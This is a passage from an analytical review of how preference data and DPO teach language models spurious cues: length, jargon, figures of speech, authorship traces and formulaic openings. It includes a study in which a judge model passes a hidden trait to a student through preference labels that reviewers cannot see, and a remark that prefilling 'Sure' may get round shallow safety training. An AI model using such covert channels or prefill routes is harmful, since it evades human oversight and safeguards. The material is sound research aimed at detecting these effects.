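| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

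Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average distance between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. But the interval for the change in miscalibration excludes zero only for vagueness and jargon. For structure and sycophancy, the reward models already favored the feature no more than people did, and the new data made them favor it even less. The method always trains against the feature, so a developer should measure how much people favor it before using the method.

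Training on length, jargon and vagueness together also worked fairly well. The preference for jargon dropped to just over 23%, close to the 20.9% among humans. The preference for verbose answers dropped to 45.2%, still well above the 33.7% among humans.

The new pairs have their own source confound. GPT-4o rewrote every new rejected response and none of the chosen ones, so a reward model could learn to give lower scores to GPT-4o's rewriting in general. This could distort its scores on other text, but it doesn't explain the drop in skew, because GPT-4o rewrote both versions of every test answer.

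### Fluency, English and one figure of speech

In a more recent study, Zhou and colleagues gave seven judge models pairs of answers to multiple-choice questions in 15 languages. The researchers knew which answer was right. When both answers were in the same language, the judges picked the right one most often in European languages and least often in Swahili and Yoruba, where two of the models were close to guessing. Labels from such a judge would be mostly noise in those languages.

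When one answer was in English and the other was not, most judges tended to favour the English one, which is perhaps understandable if the question was also in English. When the question was in another language, the results varied by judge. Aya-Expanse-32B almost always favoured English, while M-Prometheus-14B, a judge built for multilingual work, almost always favoured the language of the question.

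One possible explanation for the language bias is that judges favour more predictable text. Perplexity, a rough measure of fluency, is low when a model assigns high probability to a text. For M-Prometheus-14B, Zhou and colleagues found a modest correlation of −0.3 to −0.4 between an answer's relative perplexity and the judge's preference for it. But fluency explains at most part of the bias, because in pairs with equal perplexity gaps, the judge still favoured an English answer more when its rival was in Chinese than when its rival was also in English.

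In *Turning Bias into Bugs*, Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026) searched for the style edits that raised each judge's scores the most, and found that restyling an answer without changing its meaning can add one to two points on a nine-point scale. Ordinary differences in style will usually have a smaller effect, but two points is the entire margin that the *LLM-jp-4* team required on its ten-point scale.

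Peng and colleagues studied the Mandarin counterpart of "it's not X, it's Y". Five commercial models used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as a collection of human writing. Of 307 uses they analysed, 52.8% were correct but unnecessary. In 28.0%, the text had already settled the point, and in 24.1%, nothing in the context had suggested X.

The team then reversed the order to "Y, not X", which keeps nearly all of the content. Among the unnecessary uses, three of five reward models scored the original order higher in 68–77% of the comparisons that weren't ties. A fourth showed a weaker preference for the original order, and the fifth preferred the reversed version.

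Two judge models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol, compared the versions in both orders of presentation. Where the context gave no reason to mention X, Claude's average preference for the original was 0.563 against the reversed version and 0.630 against a version that kept only Y. The 0.630 is harder to interpret because deleting X also shortens the answer. GPT-6.1-sol showed almost no preference, at 0.517 and 0.519.

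Neither judge showed a stronger preference for the construction when the context called for it. In one example, an article says that Lionel Messi's World Cup title is not about finally winning but about redemption, although nobody had claimed otherwise. One judge called the sentence "slightly odd logically" but preferred it anyway because it "reads smoothly and passionately". Claude Sonnet 5.5 also drafted the labels marking which uses were necessary. The researchers audited those labels, but any remaining errors would make the judges look less sensitive to context than they are.

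The habit also appears in the public preference data for two families of open models. Chosen responses showed it more often than rejected ones, by 14.7% for Tülu 3 and 26.5% for OLMo 2.

Judges don't always favour the more polished text. Some pairs in *Don't Count the Edits* compare a fluent rewrite of a sentence with a more conservative correction. Where people reached a consensus, they preferred the rewrite 83.3% of the time, while the judges preferred it 66.7% of the time. The published counts imply that there were only 12 such pairs, so the difference is two pairs. This is weak evidence that judges undervalue rewrites, but it is a reason not to assume that they always overvalue them.

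### What a score margin removes

Many developers keep only the pairs with a wide score margin, in the hope that the remaining labels are clean. The following calculation comes from no published study and uses invented numbers, but it shows which errors such a filter can remove. Suppose that the gap between the judge's scores for two answers is

$$S = \Delta q + b\,\Delta z + \varepsilon$$

Here $\Delta q$ is the real difference in quality, $\Delta z$ is the difference in a style feature such as length, $b$ is how much the judge rewards that feature, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. Assume that the three quantities are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero. Quality and style gaps have a variance of 1, the noise has a variance of 0.25, and $b$ is 0.5. The variance of the score gap is then

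$$1 + 0.5^2 \times 1 + 0.25 = 1.5$$

For pairs with a score margin of $m$, the expected gaps in quality and style are

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta q \mid S=m] = \frac{m}{1.5}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\Delta z \mid S=m] = \frac{0.5\,m}{1.5}$$

A margin of 3 implies an expected gap of 2 in quality and 1 in style. Halving the margin to 1.5 halves both.

| Score margin | Expected quality gap | Expected style gap | Winner really is better | Winner has more of the style feature |
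|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 72% | 57% |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 96% | 71% |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Over 99.9% | 86% |

Requiring a wide score margin removes almost all of the wrong labels, including those caused by noise. But at every margin, the expected quality gap is twice the style gap, and the judge's preference for style accounts for one-sixth of the score difference.

The last column is more worrying because it shows that style predicts the winner better as the filter gets stricter. A stricter filter makes the labels more accurate, but the style gap also grows with the margin. A model that used only style would get 57% of the pairs right at a margin of 0.5 and 86% at a margin of 3.

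Averaging several judges also reduces the noise, but it reduces $b$ only if the judges reward different styles. To reduce style's share, a developer has to find a judge that gives style less weight or keep only pairs whose answers differ little in style, as the *LLM-jp-4* team did with its limit on length.

### A taste that the answers don't show

Anyone who reads the pairs can at least see length, lists and jargon. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge could pass on a trait unrelated to the text.

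Their student model, Qwen 2.5 7B, continued lists of numbers and wrote five continuations for each prompt. The judge was another copy of the same model. For each continuation, the team measured how probable the judge found it under an instruction that said it loved cats, and how probable it found the same numbers under a neutral instruction:

$$\Delta s = \log p(y \mid \text{cat instruction}, x) - \log p(y \mid \text{neutral instruction}, x)$$

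The team used the continuation with the highest $\Delta s$ as the chosen response and the one with the lowest as the rejected response. It then trained the student on these pairs with DPO, or on the chosen responses alone with SFT. It also trained a second student with the labels swapped. Both students then answered variations of a multiple-choice question about their favourite animal. The team repeated the experiment with lions and pandas.

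In almost all versions of the experiment, the normally trained student gave the target animal a higher probability than the swapped student did on 68–98% of the questions. Some panda runs were exceptions, at 42–52%. The training text contained only numbers, which the student had written without any instruction about animals, so the preference could only have come from the judge's selections.

Magistrali and colleagues describe the channel as one bit per example. That is slightly too low, because the judge picked a best and a worst from five continuations. There are 20 ways to do this, which allows up to 4.3 bits. The channel is still very narrow compared with text that a biased model writes itself.

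The result depends on a judge that supplied exact probabilities for every token and shared the student's architecture, whereas most judges give a verdict in words. When the team instead asked the judge which of two responses it preferred, instructing it to love the animal did not produce a reliable effect. Fine-tuning the judge beforehand to love the animal strengthened its influence, though the effect was still weaker than in the main experiment. A second round of training strengthened the preference with SFT and generally weakened it with DPO.

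*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a judge's traits can also pass to a student through reinforcement learning, with the judge's scores as the reward. The researchers trained students in pairs from the same starting weights, giving the two students judges with different favourite animals, so that changes common to both runs would cancel out. A developer with number data like Magistrali and colleagues' would not find the problem by reading the preference pairs, since neither the chosen nor the rejected responses mention an animal.

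## What expert rewriting adds, and the traces it leaves

A judge model can only rank the answers it receives, and if it hasn't learned the developer's standard, it will rank them by a different standard. A person who knows the subject can write an answer that is missing from the set. But people leave traces in their writing, and because a rewritten answer nearly always becomes the chosen response, those traces help predict the label.

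### From a corrected word to a new answer

Suppose a model answers the question about the moons of Mars with a greeting, a bulleted list and the wrong name for the second moon. An astronomer making a light correction would only replace the name. If she edits heavily, she might also cut the greeting, turn the list into a sentence and add that Phobos is slowly spiralling towards the planet. Or she might ignore the answer and write her own paragraph.

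| Kind of rewriting | What it buys | Mark of authorship |
|---|---|---|
| Light correction | A right fact in place of a wrong one | A few words in another hand, or a clash with the sentences around them |
| Heavy editing | Judgement about what to keep, cut and qualify | The editor's habits, such as plainer or fuller prose, on top of the model's structure |
| Writing from scratch | A line of reasoning, or a norm, that no candidate followed | Everything: wording, length, layout and order |

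### Scholars against models

NADA contains all three kinds of rewriting. Its seven experts worked in three teams, each led by a scholar with more than 15 years of academic experience. According to Sencar and colleagues, the experts refined a model's answer if it was a useful starting point, and usually replaced it if it had fundamental errors, missed an essential distinction or used unsuitable reasoning.

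Much of what the experts added was judgement. Under the framework, answers should separate positions with broad consensus from majority and minority views, and leave a question open where the tradition allows personal choice. When the experts later reviewed the trained models, they repeatedly found a failure that Sencar and colleagues call "normative evasion", in which a fluent answer with no false statements lists perspectives but never addresses the moral question. A judge model that scores clarity and completeness could easily rate such an answer highly.

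Gemma 3 27B, which screened the experts' answers for general quality, gave the three teams average ratings of 4.90, 3.87 and 3.91 out of 5. The gap of about one point between the first team and the other two suggests that the teams wrote in noticeably different ways, although they worked from the same principles and their leads reviewed one another's output.

The teams also relied on models to different degrees. In the SFT data, the team averaging 4.90 labeled 99.8% of its answers human-written (a label that includes lightly edited model text), and the team averaging 3.91 labeled 90.5% that way. The team averaging 3.87 took 47.3% of its answers word for word from language models.

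Language models also translated between Arabic and English and did the final polish. Sencar and colleagues describe the polish only for the curated answers. If the rejected responses were not polished, the polishing model's punctuation and layout also distinguish chosen responses from rejected ones.

### What the NADA data taught

To test the data, the team trained three versions of a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. The baseline used only the existing training collection. The second also used NADA's 2,782 example answers at the SFT stage, and the third used those answers plus the 5,386 preference pairs. All three went through DPO on the existing pairs.

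The three team leads then compared the models' answers to 150 new prompts without knowing which model had written each answer. For each comparison they could pick a winner, call a tie or say that both answers failed. The table gives the share of individual judgements.

| Comparison | First model better | Second model better | Tie | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline against SFT data | 14.4% | 51.3% | 19.8% | 14.4% |
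| Baseline against SFT data plus pairs | 12.7% | 45.8% | 22.8% | 18.8% |
| SFT data against SFT data plus pairs | 20.9% | 28.0% | 36.4% | 14.7% |

The example answers made up less than 0.1% of the 2.94 million SFT examples, yet the leads preferred the model trained with them more than three times as often as the baseline (p < .001).

The preference pairs helped much less. The margin of 28.0% to 20.9% has a one-sided p-value of .166, which a two-sided test would double. The three leads also agreed poorly. Fleiss' κ, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.142 over all the comparisons and only 0.036 for this one. Sencar and colleagues' figures show that one lead preferred the model without the pairs slightly more often, by 10.7% to 10.0%, although they describe the direction as consistent across all three.

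The small effect is less surprising because the model had probably already trained on most of the chosen responses before DPO began. The preference data uses 2,243 of the 2,546 prompts in the SFT data, leaving out the 303 that had no answer an expert had marked unacceptable. The pairs therefore mainly added the rejected responses. These pairs also made up less than 3% of the 195,000 pairs in the mixture.

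The pairs may even have done some harm. Two of the three leads found the second model's answers adequate on most of the prompts where they judged that both the baseline and the third model had failed. Sencar and colleagues conclude that DPO made some answers worse. With agreement this low, part of the change could also come from a lead judging similar answers inconsistently.

### Longer answers, and two explanations for them

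Both models trained on NADA wrote much longer answers. The mean rose from 152 words for the baseline to 340 with the SFT data and 335 with the pairs as well. Sencar and colleagues put this at about 2.7 times the baseline length, but the ratio of those means is about 2.2. (An average of the ratios for individual prompts could come out at 2.7, but they don't describe the figure that way.)

Longer responses also won more often. In comparisons with the baseline, the correlation between the difference in length and the outcome was 0.355 for the model with the SFT data and 0.245 for the model with both. An evaluator who simply liked long answers would produce correlations like these.

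Sencar and colleagues reply that the framework requires fuller answers, because an answer has to give context and set out the scholarly positions where they differ, and that the baseline's short answers often failed by leaving these out. They add that the evaluation rubric prioritises completeness and good reasoning, though the instructions to the evaluators list those fourth and fifth of six criteria, after factual correctness, consistency with the framework and faithfulness to the prompt. The reply is plausible for questions on which scholars disagree, but they accept that it doesn't rule out a separate preference for verbosity.

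The increase in length came with the example answers. Adding the preference pairs barely changed the mean length and narrowed the spread. The longest answer dropped from 2,188 words to 913, while the median rose from 260 to 289. So length can't explain the small lead in the last row of the table.

NADA's source confound could have affected its evaluation if the model lowered its DPO loss by learning to sound like the scholars. The leads who evaluated the model had also supervised the writing of the scholars' answers, and they might favour prose that resembles their teams' work even without knowing which model produced it. Nobody has tested this. Models wrote both answers in 487 of the pairs, and training on those separately would have been one way to start.

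### Edits that follow someone else's comments

NADA's experts both identified what was wrong with an answer and fixed it. *HelpSteer3*, by Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025), split these jobs between two groups. Three to five people commented on each model-written answer, and a separate group used the comments to edit it. For science and programming prompts, annotators needed a relevant degree or work experience. The team barred all annotators from using language models.

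Wang and colleagues did not give editors the answers that most annotators had rated perfectly helpful, which had nothing to fix, or those rated not helpful, which would have needed a complete rewrite. Their 14,461 edited answers therefore cover only the middle of the helpfulness range.

In most subjects, the edits hardly changed the average length. Answers to general prompts grew by 34 characters from about 1,700, while science answers shrank by 28 and multilingual ones by 91. But programming answers grew by 782 characters, or 35%, probably because editors added comments, explanations and code for cases the original did not handle. If a developer paired each edited answer with its original, the programming pairs would contain a strong length cue and the others very little. The overall average increase of 170 characters hides this difference.

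Even two edits of the same answer can differ in length. Early in the project, some editors ignored the comments and made the changes they thought best, so the team collected other edits that followed the comments. These were about 155 characters longer on average than the edits that ignored them. Wang and colleagues suspect that careless editors tended to shorten answers because deleting text is easier than writing it.

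### A model that learned to copy

Training on the edits also caused a problem. Wang and colleagues used SFT to teach a 70-billion-parameter model to reproduce the human edit when given a prompt, an answer and the comments. The trained model returned about 30% of answers unchanged, even when the comments described clear faults.

Their explanation is that SFT scores every token, and a human edit keeps most of the original tokens. For example, if an editor changes 15 words of a 300-word answer, a model that copies its input gets 285 words right. Only 5% of the training target rewards editing.

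To fix this, the team built pairs with the good edit as the chosen response and the unchanged answer as the rejected one, and mixed them in equal numbers with pairs of good and bad edits. They trained a reward model on this mix and used it for reinforcement learning. The plain copying stopped. On Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, the whole editing system's score rose only from 86.4 to 87.0, well within the margin of error. Its outputs on another benchmark grew from about 2,280 to 2,610 characters.

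The team also trained an editing model without the comments. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which has easier prompts, it did better than the SFT model that had the comments (67.4 against 64.4). On Arena Hard it did worse (84.5 against 86.4), and slightly worse than making no edits (85.0). Perhaps edits without reasons teach general polish, which helps with easy questions but not hard ones. The differences on Arena Hard are again small compared with the uncertainty.

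### Professional writers and model prose

Creative writers mostly reworded and cut, whereas programmers lengthened what they edited. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) paid 18 writers with formal creative-writing training to improve 1,057 paragraphs of fiction and creative non-fiction by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. The resulting corpus, LAMP, contains 8,035 edits, or about eight per paragraph of some 200 words. Of these edits, 74% were replacements, 18% deletions and 8% insertions.

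The most common complaints were awkward wording (28%), poor sentence structure (20%), needless exposition (18%) and clichés (17%), in similar proportions for all three models. The word "unspoken" appeared in about 15% of the models' paragraphs. This is a good argument for editing answers rather than choosing between them, because picking the best candidate can't remove tics if every candidate has them. Chakrabarty and colleagues add that two separate answers may differ in many ways, which makes the reason for a preference unclear, whereas an edited answer stays close to the original.

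The writers seemed to have different thresholds for making an edit. When three of them edited the same 50 paragraphs, one made 9.4 edits per paragraph and the others made 6.0 and 6.3. They agreed moderately on which passages to change, but much less on what was wrong with them.

Twelve of the writers later ranked three versions of each of 200 paragraphs they had not seen: the original, a colleague's edit and a model's edit. The human edit came first 65% of the time, with an average rank of about 1.5, and the original averaged about 2.5. So these readers considered the edits improvements, though readers without the same training might not agree.

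### A measure of quality, or of authorship?

Such edits can also train a reward model. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained several on LAMP, where the edited paragraph is always ranked above the original, and tested them on 4,729 comparisons from five datasets. The best model picked the preferred text 74.3% of the time on average across the datasets. GPT-4o, used as a judge without examples, scored 40.9%, and OpenAI's o3 scored 64.3%. In one case, a language model preferred its own paragraph to one by the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux.

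But Pangram, a program that only detects AI text, scored 65.0%, higher than every judge model in the test. One of the five datasets pairs human writing with AI writing, and Pangram scored 100% on it, so the human text must be the labelled winner every time. The reward model scored 99.8%. A model can get a perfect score on that dataset by recognising which text is human, without judging quality, and one trained to prefer human edits may well have learned to do that.

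The comparison is fairer without this dataset. Over the other four, the reward model averages 67.9% and Pangram 56.2%. On pairs where people wrote both texts, the reward model scored 67.3% and Pangram 47.3%. The edits taught the reward model something beyond authorship, though less than the headline figure suggests. On the dataset of crowd-sourced votes, it scored 51.0%, close to guessing.

Better evidence comes from a test in which models wrote all the candidates. The team had a model generate 20 edits of a draft, then asked nine professional writers to rank the draft, a random edit and the edit the reward model scored highest. The average ranks were 2.26, 2.09 and 1.58. The same model wrote both edits, so the gap between them can't be due to a difference between human and machine prose.

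The authorship problem returned when Chakrabarty and colleagues wanted to score published literature. They found that a reward model trained only on edited AI paragraphs had not fully learned to reward good human writing, so they added 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors, each scored 10, and 80 by creative-writing students, each scored 7.5. They based these scores on who had written each paragraph, not on a reading of it.

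After retraining, the reward model gave passages by award-winning authors a median score of 8.9, while language models working from short prompts had medians between 4.8 and 6.6. Chakrabarty and colleagues take this as evidence that the reward model generalises, because most of the test authors were new to it. A detector of literary prose would also produce these scores if every example of such prose in its training data had been scored 10.

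### Refusals in the model's own words

Developers at Bilibili, a Chinese video platform, wanted to teach a model with 1.9 billion parameters to refuse unsafe requests (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Index SLM Technical Report*). They tried using refusals from a human-written collection as the chosen responses, paired with the model's ordinary answers, but decided against it. Instead, they instructed the model to refuse and used the refusals it wrote as the chosen responses.

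Li and colleagues chose the model's own refusals over human-written ones, which had high perplexity under the model. They report that training towards the human-written refusals made the model refuse too often and forget other skills. They publish no refusal rates or other figures for this comparison, so readers can't tell how large the difference was. Their before-and-after scores cover the entire DPO stage, which used over 100,000 pairs for writing, instructions and safety together. The average rose from 2.295 to 2.318 out of 3 on a benchmark with no safety category.

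Their published example suggests another explanation. Asked how to create a computer virus, the human writer apologises, says they cannot answer for now and invites a different question. The model's refusal explains what a virus does, notes that spreading one is illegal and suggests ways to protect a computer. The human refusal would fit any request, so a model trained on many like it could easily learn to refuse everything. If the rest of the collection is similar, the stock wording may be causing the trouble, not human authorship. Refusals that people wrote for each specific request would be a better test.

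### Small edits or fresh texts

A minimal edit leaves the two responses with almost all their words in common, so the preference label reflects little besides the fix. But the edit also keeps the model's habits. If both responses open with the same compliment, the pair does nothing to discourage it, and if the developer also uses the edited responses for SFT, that trains the model to give the compliment.

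A response written from scratch avoids these habits, unless its author has adopted them or a model polished the result. Rewriting can also fix faults that small edits can't. An astronomer can correct a moon's name by changing one word, but an answer that avoids a moral question needs a different argument from the start. However, the new text differs from the rejected one in every respect. Corrections vary from prompt to prompt, while an author's habits recur in every answer, which probably makes the habits easier for a model to learn than the corrections.

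Heavy editing has some of each benefit and some of each problem. It can be fairly cheap. LAMP's writers earned $100 for 25 paragraphs, which took them about seven minutes each. NADA's seven experts averaged about 400 answers each in a year.

A developer could use fresh answers as SFT examples and small edits as preference pairs. SFT has no rejected response, so it can't teach a contrast between authors, and the copying problem in HelpSteer3 suggests that lightly edited answers make weak SFT targets. NADA's results fit this division loosely, since the experts' answers helped a great deal as SFT examples and little as chosen responses. They don't confirm it, because the SFT stage came first and used largely the same answers. The division also wouldn't keep an author's style out of the model, since NADA's answers had more than doubled in length before the model was trained on any of the experts'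 preference pairs.

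## How the training loss turns a surface difference into learned behaviour

The model learns an expert's phrasing or a judge's preferred layout through the training loss. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya and colleagues used a simplified model with a known list of features to work out how this happens in DPO. They assume that changing a spurious feature, such as a greeting, doesn't change which answer people prefer when the core features, such as the number of moons, stay the same.

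The developer has to decide whether a feature is spurious or core. Length is spurious if the extra words are padding, and core if the question needs a full answer, as Sencar and colleagues argued for NADA.

### The margin as a sum of two parts

The simplified model is log-linear, which means that the log-probability of an answer is a weighted sum of its features, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. Training can change the weights but not the features. Take one core feature $c$ and one spurious feature $s$. The DPO margin, which is the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected response's, is then

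$$M = w_c\,\Delta c + w_s\,\Delta s$$

Here $\Delta c$ and $\Delta s$ are the chosen response's features minus the rejected response's. The weights $w_c$ and $w_s$ are $\beta$ times the changes training has made to the model's original weights.

The loss on a pair is $-\log\sigma(M)$, so DPO here is logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum. Each pair pushes the spurious weight in the direction of $\Delta s$ with a strength proportional to $1-\sigma(M)$. At the start $M$ is 0, so this factor is ½ for every pair. If greetings are more common in the chosen responses, more pairs push towards greetings than away from them, and the model starts to favour greetings from the first step. The factor shrinks as the margin grows, and is only 0.05 at $M=3$.

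### A greeting that outweighs a right answer

Suppose that in every pair exactly one response is correct and exactly one opens with a greeting. The chosen response is correct in 80% of pairs and has the greeting in 95%, and whether it is correct is independent of whether it has the greeting. These numbers are invented.

| | Chosen response has the greeting | Rejected response has the greeting |
|---|---|---|
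| Chosen response is correct | 76% | 4% |
| Rejected response is correct | 19% | 1% |

The best weights reproduce the odds in this table. When one answer is both correct and friendly, it wins 76 times for every loss, so $w_c + w_s = \ln 76$. When the correct answer is the one without the greeting, it wins 4 times for every 19 losses, so $w_c - w_s = \ln(4/19)$. Solving the two equations gives

$$w_c = \ln 4 \approx 1.39, \qquad w_s = \ln 19 \approx 2.94$$

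When the two features conflict, the model gives the correct answer a probability of winning of 4/23, or 0.17.

Because 2.94 is larger than 1.39, the model gives a higher reward to the answer with the greeting in every pair. It agrees with 95% of the labels, while a model that always preferred the correct answer would agree with only 80%. A developer choosing by training accuracy would therefore pick the worse model. If a test attached greetings at random, this model would favour the correct answer only half the time.

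The spurious weight also grows without limit as $p$ rises from 95% towards 100%, because $\ln(p/(1-p))$ does. At 100%, the source confound is complete and no pair counts against authorship, so the model can keep lowering the loss slightly by relying more on authorship until training stops.

### Two routes to a spurious weight

For features that take more than two values, Moya and colleagues find an approximate solution by assuming that margins stay small. Let $m_c$ and $m_s$ be the averages of $\Delta c$ and $\Delta s$, let $v_c$ and $v_s$ be the averages of their squares, and let $k$ be the average of their product. With one feature of each kind, their result becomes

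$$w_s \approx \frac{2\,(v_c\,m_s - k\,m_c)}{v_c v_s - k^2}$$

The term with $m_s$ is the mean route. If chosen responses have more of the spurious feature on average, the model gives that feature weight even when $k$ is zero.

Moya and colleagues call the term with $k$ leakage. It can produce a spurious weight even when the feature is equally common among chosen and rejected responses. In half of an invented dataset, the chosen response is 3 points better and has the greeting. In the other half, the chosen response is 1 point better and the rejected response has the greeting. Then $m_s = 0$, $m_c = 2$, $v_c = 5$, $v_s = 1$ and $k = 1$, which gives $w_s = -1$.

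The model learns to penalise greetings, although half the winners have one. Under the approximation, a pair stops changing the weights once its margin reaches 2. A core weight of 1 alone would give margins of 3 and 1, and adding a weight of −1 on the greeting brings both to 2. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues say that features correlated with core ones "inherit their predictive signal", which suggests that the model would favour those features. Leakage can also make the model penalise a feature, as it does here.

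The two terms can cancel in one important case, although the original paper treats this as an exception that almost never occurs. Suppose the correct answer has the greeting in 90% of pairs, and annotators pick the correct answer 80% of the time whether or not it has the greeting. The answer with the greeting then wins 74% of the time. But the correct answer's odds of winning are 4 to 1 in both cases, so $w_c + w_s$ and $w_c - w_s$ both equal $\ln 4$, and $w_s$ is zero.

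So a style feature can be more common among the winners without doing any damage. It does damage if it still helps predict the winner after the model has accounted for the substance. This can happen because the judge favours the style itself, as many of the judge models described earlier did, or because the model can't recognise the substance well. A small model that can't identify the correct number of moons for Mars may still use the greeting to predict which answer is right.

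### Why more data doesn't help

The weights depend only on averages over the data source. In the first greeting example, the expected odds when the features conflict are 4 to 19 with either a thousand pairs or a million. The larger dataset only makes the estimate more accurate.

Moya and colleagues make this precise by splitting the model's shortfall in use into two parts. The first is error from having a limited sample. Their bound on this error shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows, apart from a small effect of regularisation. The second is the gap between the best model for the training data and the best model for the situations where people use it. Adding more pairs from the same source doesn't change this gap. Relying on greetings does no harm if they accompany good answers as often in use as in training.

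The team tested this on a small neural network whose inputs mixed the core and spurious features, so the network never saw them separately. For the test, the team reversed the correlation between the two kinds of feature. In *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post explaining the paper, the researchers report that accuracy was around 25% with both 2,000 and 128,000 training pairs. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the network was mostly following the spurious features.

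They also used DPO to train Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, to choose between two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined each hotel's true value. In the training data, irrelevant details such as lobby size and street number correlated with that value at 0.99. Accuracy was 92% when the correlation held, 74% without it and 64% when they reversed it.

Llama's failure is milder than the network's. A model that used only the irrelevant details would have scored well below 50% in the reversed test, so Llama must have learned a good deal about what makes a hotel better. The correlation of 0.99 is also much stronger than that of most style cues in real data, such as jargon in Skywork, which has a win rate of 54.4%.

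### What the simplified model leaves out

A real language model doesn't have a fixed list of features. Training can change how it represents an answer or what it believes about the world, as well as how much weight it gives each feature. The post argues that short training runs may mostly reweight features the model already has, because that is probably the easiest way to lower the loss. This is plausible, but the experiments test only whether the results look similar, not whether the model changes this way.

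The small-margin assumption replaces the curve $\sigma(M)$ with the straight line $½ + M/4$, which is off by less than 0.02 for margins up to 1. In the first greeting example, the margin reaches 4.33 when the two features agree, and the line gives an impossible probability of 1.58. Using the approximation there would produce weights of 0.32 for the right answer and 1.63 for the greeting, instead of 1.39 and 2.94. The greeting would still outweigh the right answer, but both weights would be too small.

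Weight on a spurious feature doesn't always cause a measurable problem. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT, DPO and a related method, KTO, on synthetic tasks with weak and strong spurious correlations. Stronger correlations often, but not always, made models perform worse. DPO and KTO could be fairly robust in mathematical reasoning, while SFT held up better on complex tasks with a lot of context.

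Moya and colleagues' main remedy is to train on ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in style, with each answer labelled the winner half the time.

### The opening can carry the label

The simplified model treats an answer as a single list of features, but a language model writes it one token at a time. DPO uses only the total over all the tokens, so a few of them can account for most of the margin.

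Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, tested how much of each response is needed for training. They kept only the beginning of both responses in every pair, cutting each to the same fraction of its original length. They then trained reward models on three datasets and used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Skywork. The table gives the reward models' accuracy on RewardBench and the DPO models' length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, both in per cent.

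| Part of each response kept | Reward model, Skywork | Reward model, UltraFeedback | Reward model, RLHFlow | DPO model, Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 75.9 | 73.9 | 66.0 | 24.9 |
| First 50% | 75.9 | 73.3 | 72.2 | 25.2 |
| First 40% | 76.4 | 71.9 | 69.7 | 24.9 |
| First 33% | 70.0 | 70.2 | 62.4 | 23.5 |
| First 25% | 69.9 | 63.6 | 55.6 | 21.1 |

Discarding the second half of every answer made little difference, and for RLHFlow it helped. But training on only the first quarter gave the Llama model no benefit over its pre-DPO score of 21.5. In these results, the useful signal is in the first 40–50% of an answer, not just in its first few words.

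The overall scores also don't show that accuracy fell on some tasks. Training on half of each Skywork answer raised the reward model's accuracy on reasoning questions from 70.4% to 77.7%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary chat from 80.7% to 73.2%. Qi and colleagues also cut every answer by the same proportion, so an answer that was twice as long as the other in its pair stayed twice as long, and the reward models could still use length.

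Other results point more directly to the opening of an answer. Reward models trained on only the first 10% of each UltraFeedback answer picked the winner 70.5% of the time on average, compared with 88% for full answers. When Qi and colleagues compared a DPO-trained model with its SFT starting point token by token, the two models' predictions differed most at the beginning of an answer and became more similar as it went on. This may be partly because both models would continue a given opening in much the same way.

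This matters most for answers with formulaic openings, such as refusals. Suppose every chosen response in a set of safety pairs begins "I'm sorry, but" and every rejected one begins "Sure". The first few tokens then predict every label, and if all the prompts are unsafe, the model could learn to apologise whether or not a prompt is safe. The stock refusals that Bilibili's developers decided against carry the same risk.

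A model trained this way may also have learned little about what to write after the opening. If a user gets it to start with "Sure", the rest of the answer could be much the same as before the safety training. To avoid this, a developer could vary the wording of refusals and add harmless prompts where the refusal is the rejected response.

### The chosen answer can become less likely

A formulaic opening often has a high probability before DPO starts, which leaves little room to raise it. If the model already begins with "I'm sorry" half the time, raising that to certainty adds only $\ln 2$, or 0.69, to the log-ratio for those words. With $\beta = 0.1$, that adds 0.07 to the margin. The rejected response's log-probability has no lower limit, so most of the increase in the margin has to come from lowering it.

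The loss can fall even while the chosen response becomes less likely. In the earlier calculation with invented numbers, the chosen response became $e^2$ times as likely and the rejected one $e^3$ times less likely, for a margin of 0.5. If the chosen response instead becomes $e$ times less likely and the rejected one $e^6$ times less likely, the margin is $0.1 \times (-1 + 6)$, which is also 0.5. The loss is the same in both cases, but in the second case both responses lose probability, which must go to answers outside the pair.

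In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement and study where the probability goes. They gave three small models a statement and asked each for a one-word response on whether it agreed. They trained each model with SFT on the preferred words, then with DPO on a single prompt.

The preferred word lost at least 21 percentage points of probability in every run. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 99% to 3%, but mostly harmless variants such as "yes" replaced it. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 85% to 1% and made "Yes" more likely.

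A model stores a list of numbers, called a vector, for each word. DPO shifts the model's internal state in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's. The subtraction removes much of what the two words have in common. Here is an invented example with two numbers per word, one for negation and one for emphasis.

| Word | Vector | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | (1, 0.2) | −0.36 |
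| Never (rejected) | (1.2, 1) | −1.04 |
| Yes | (−1, 0) | +0.20 |

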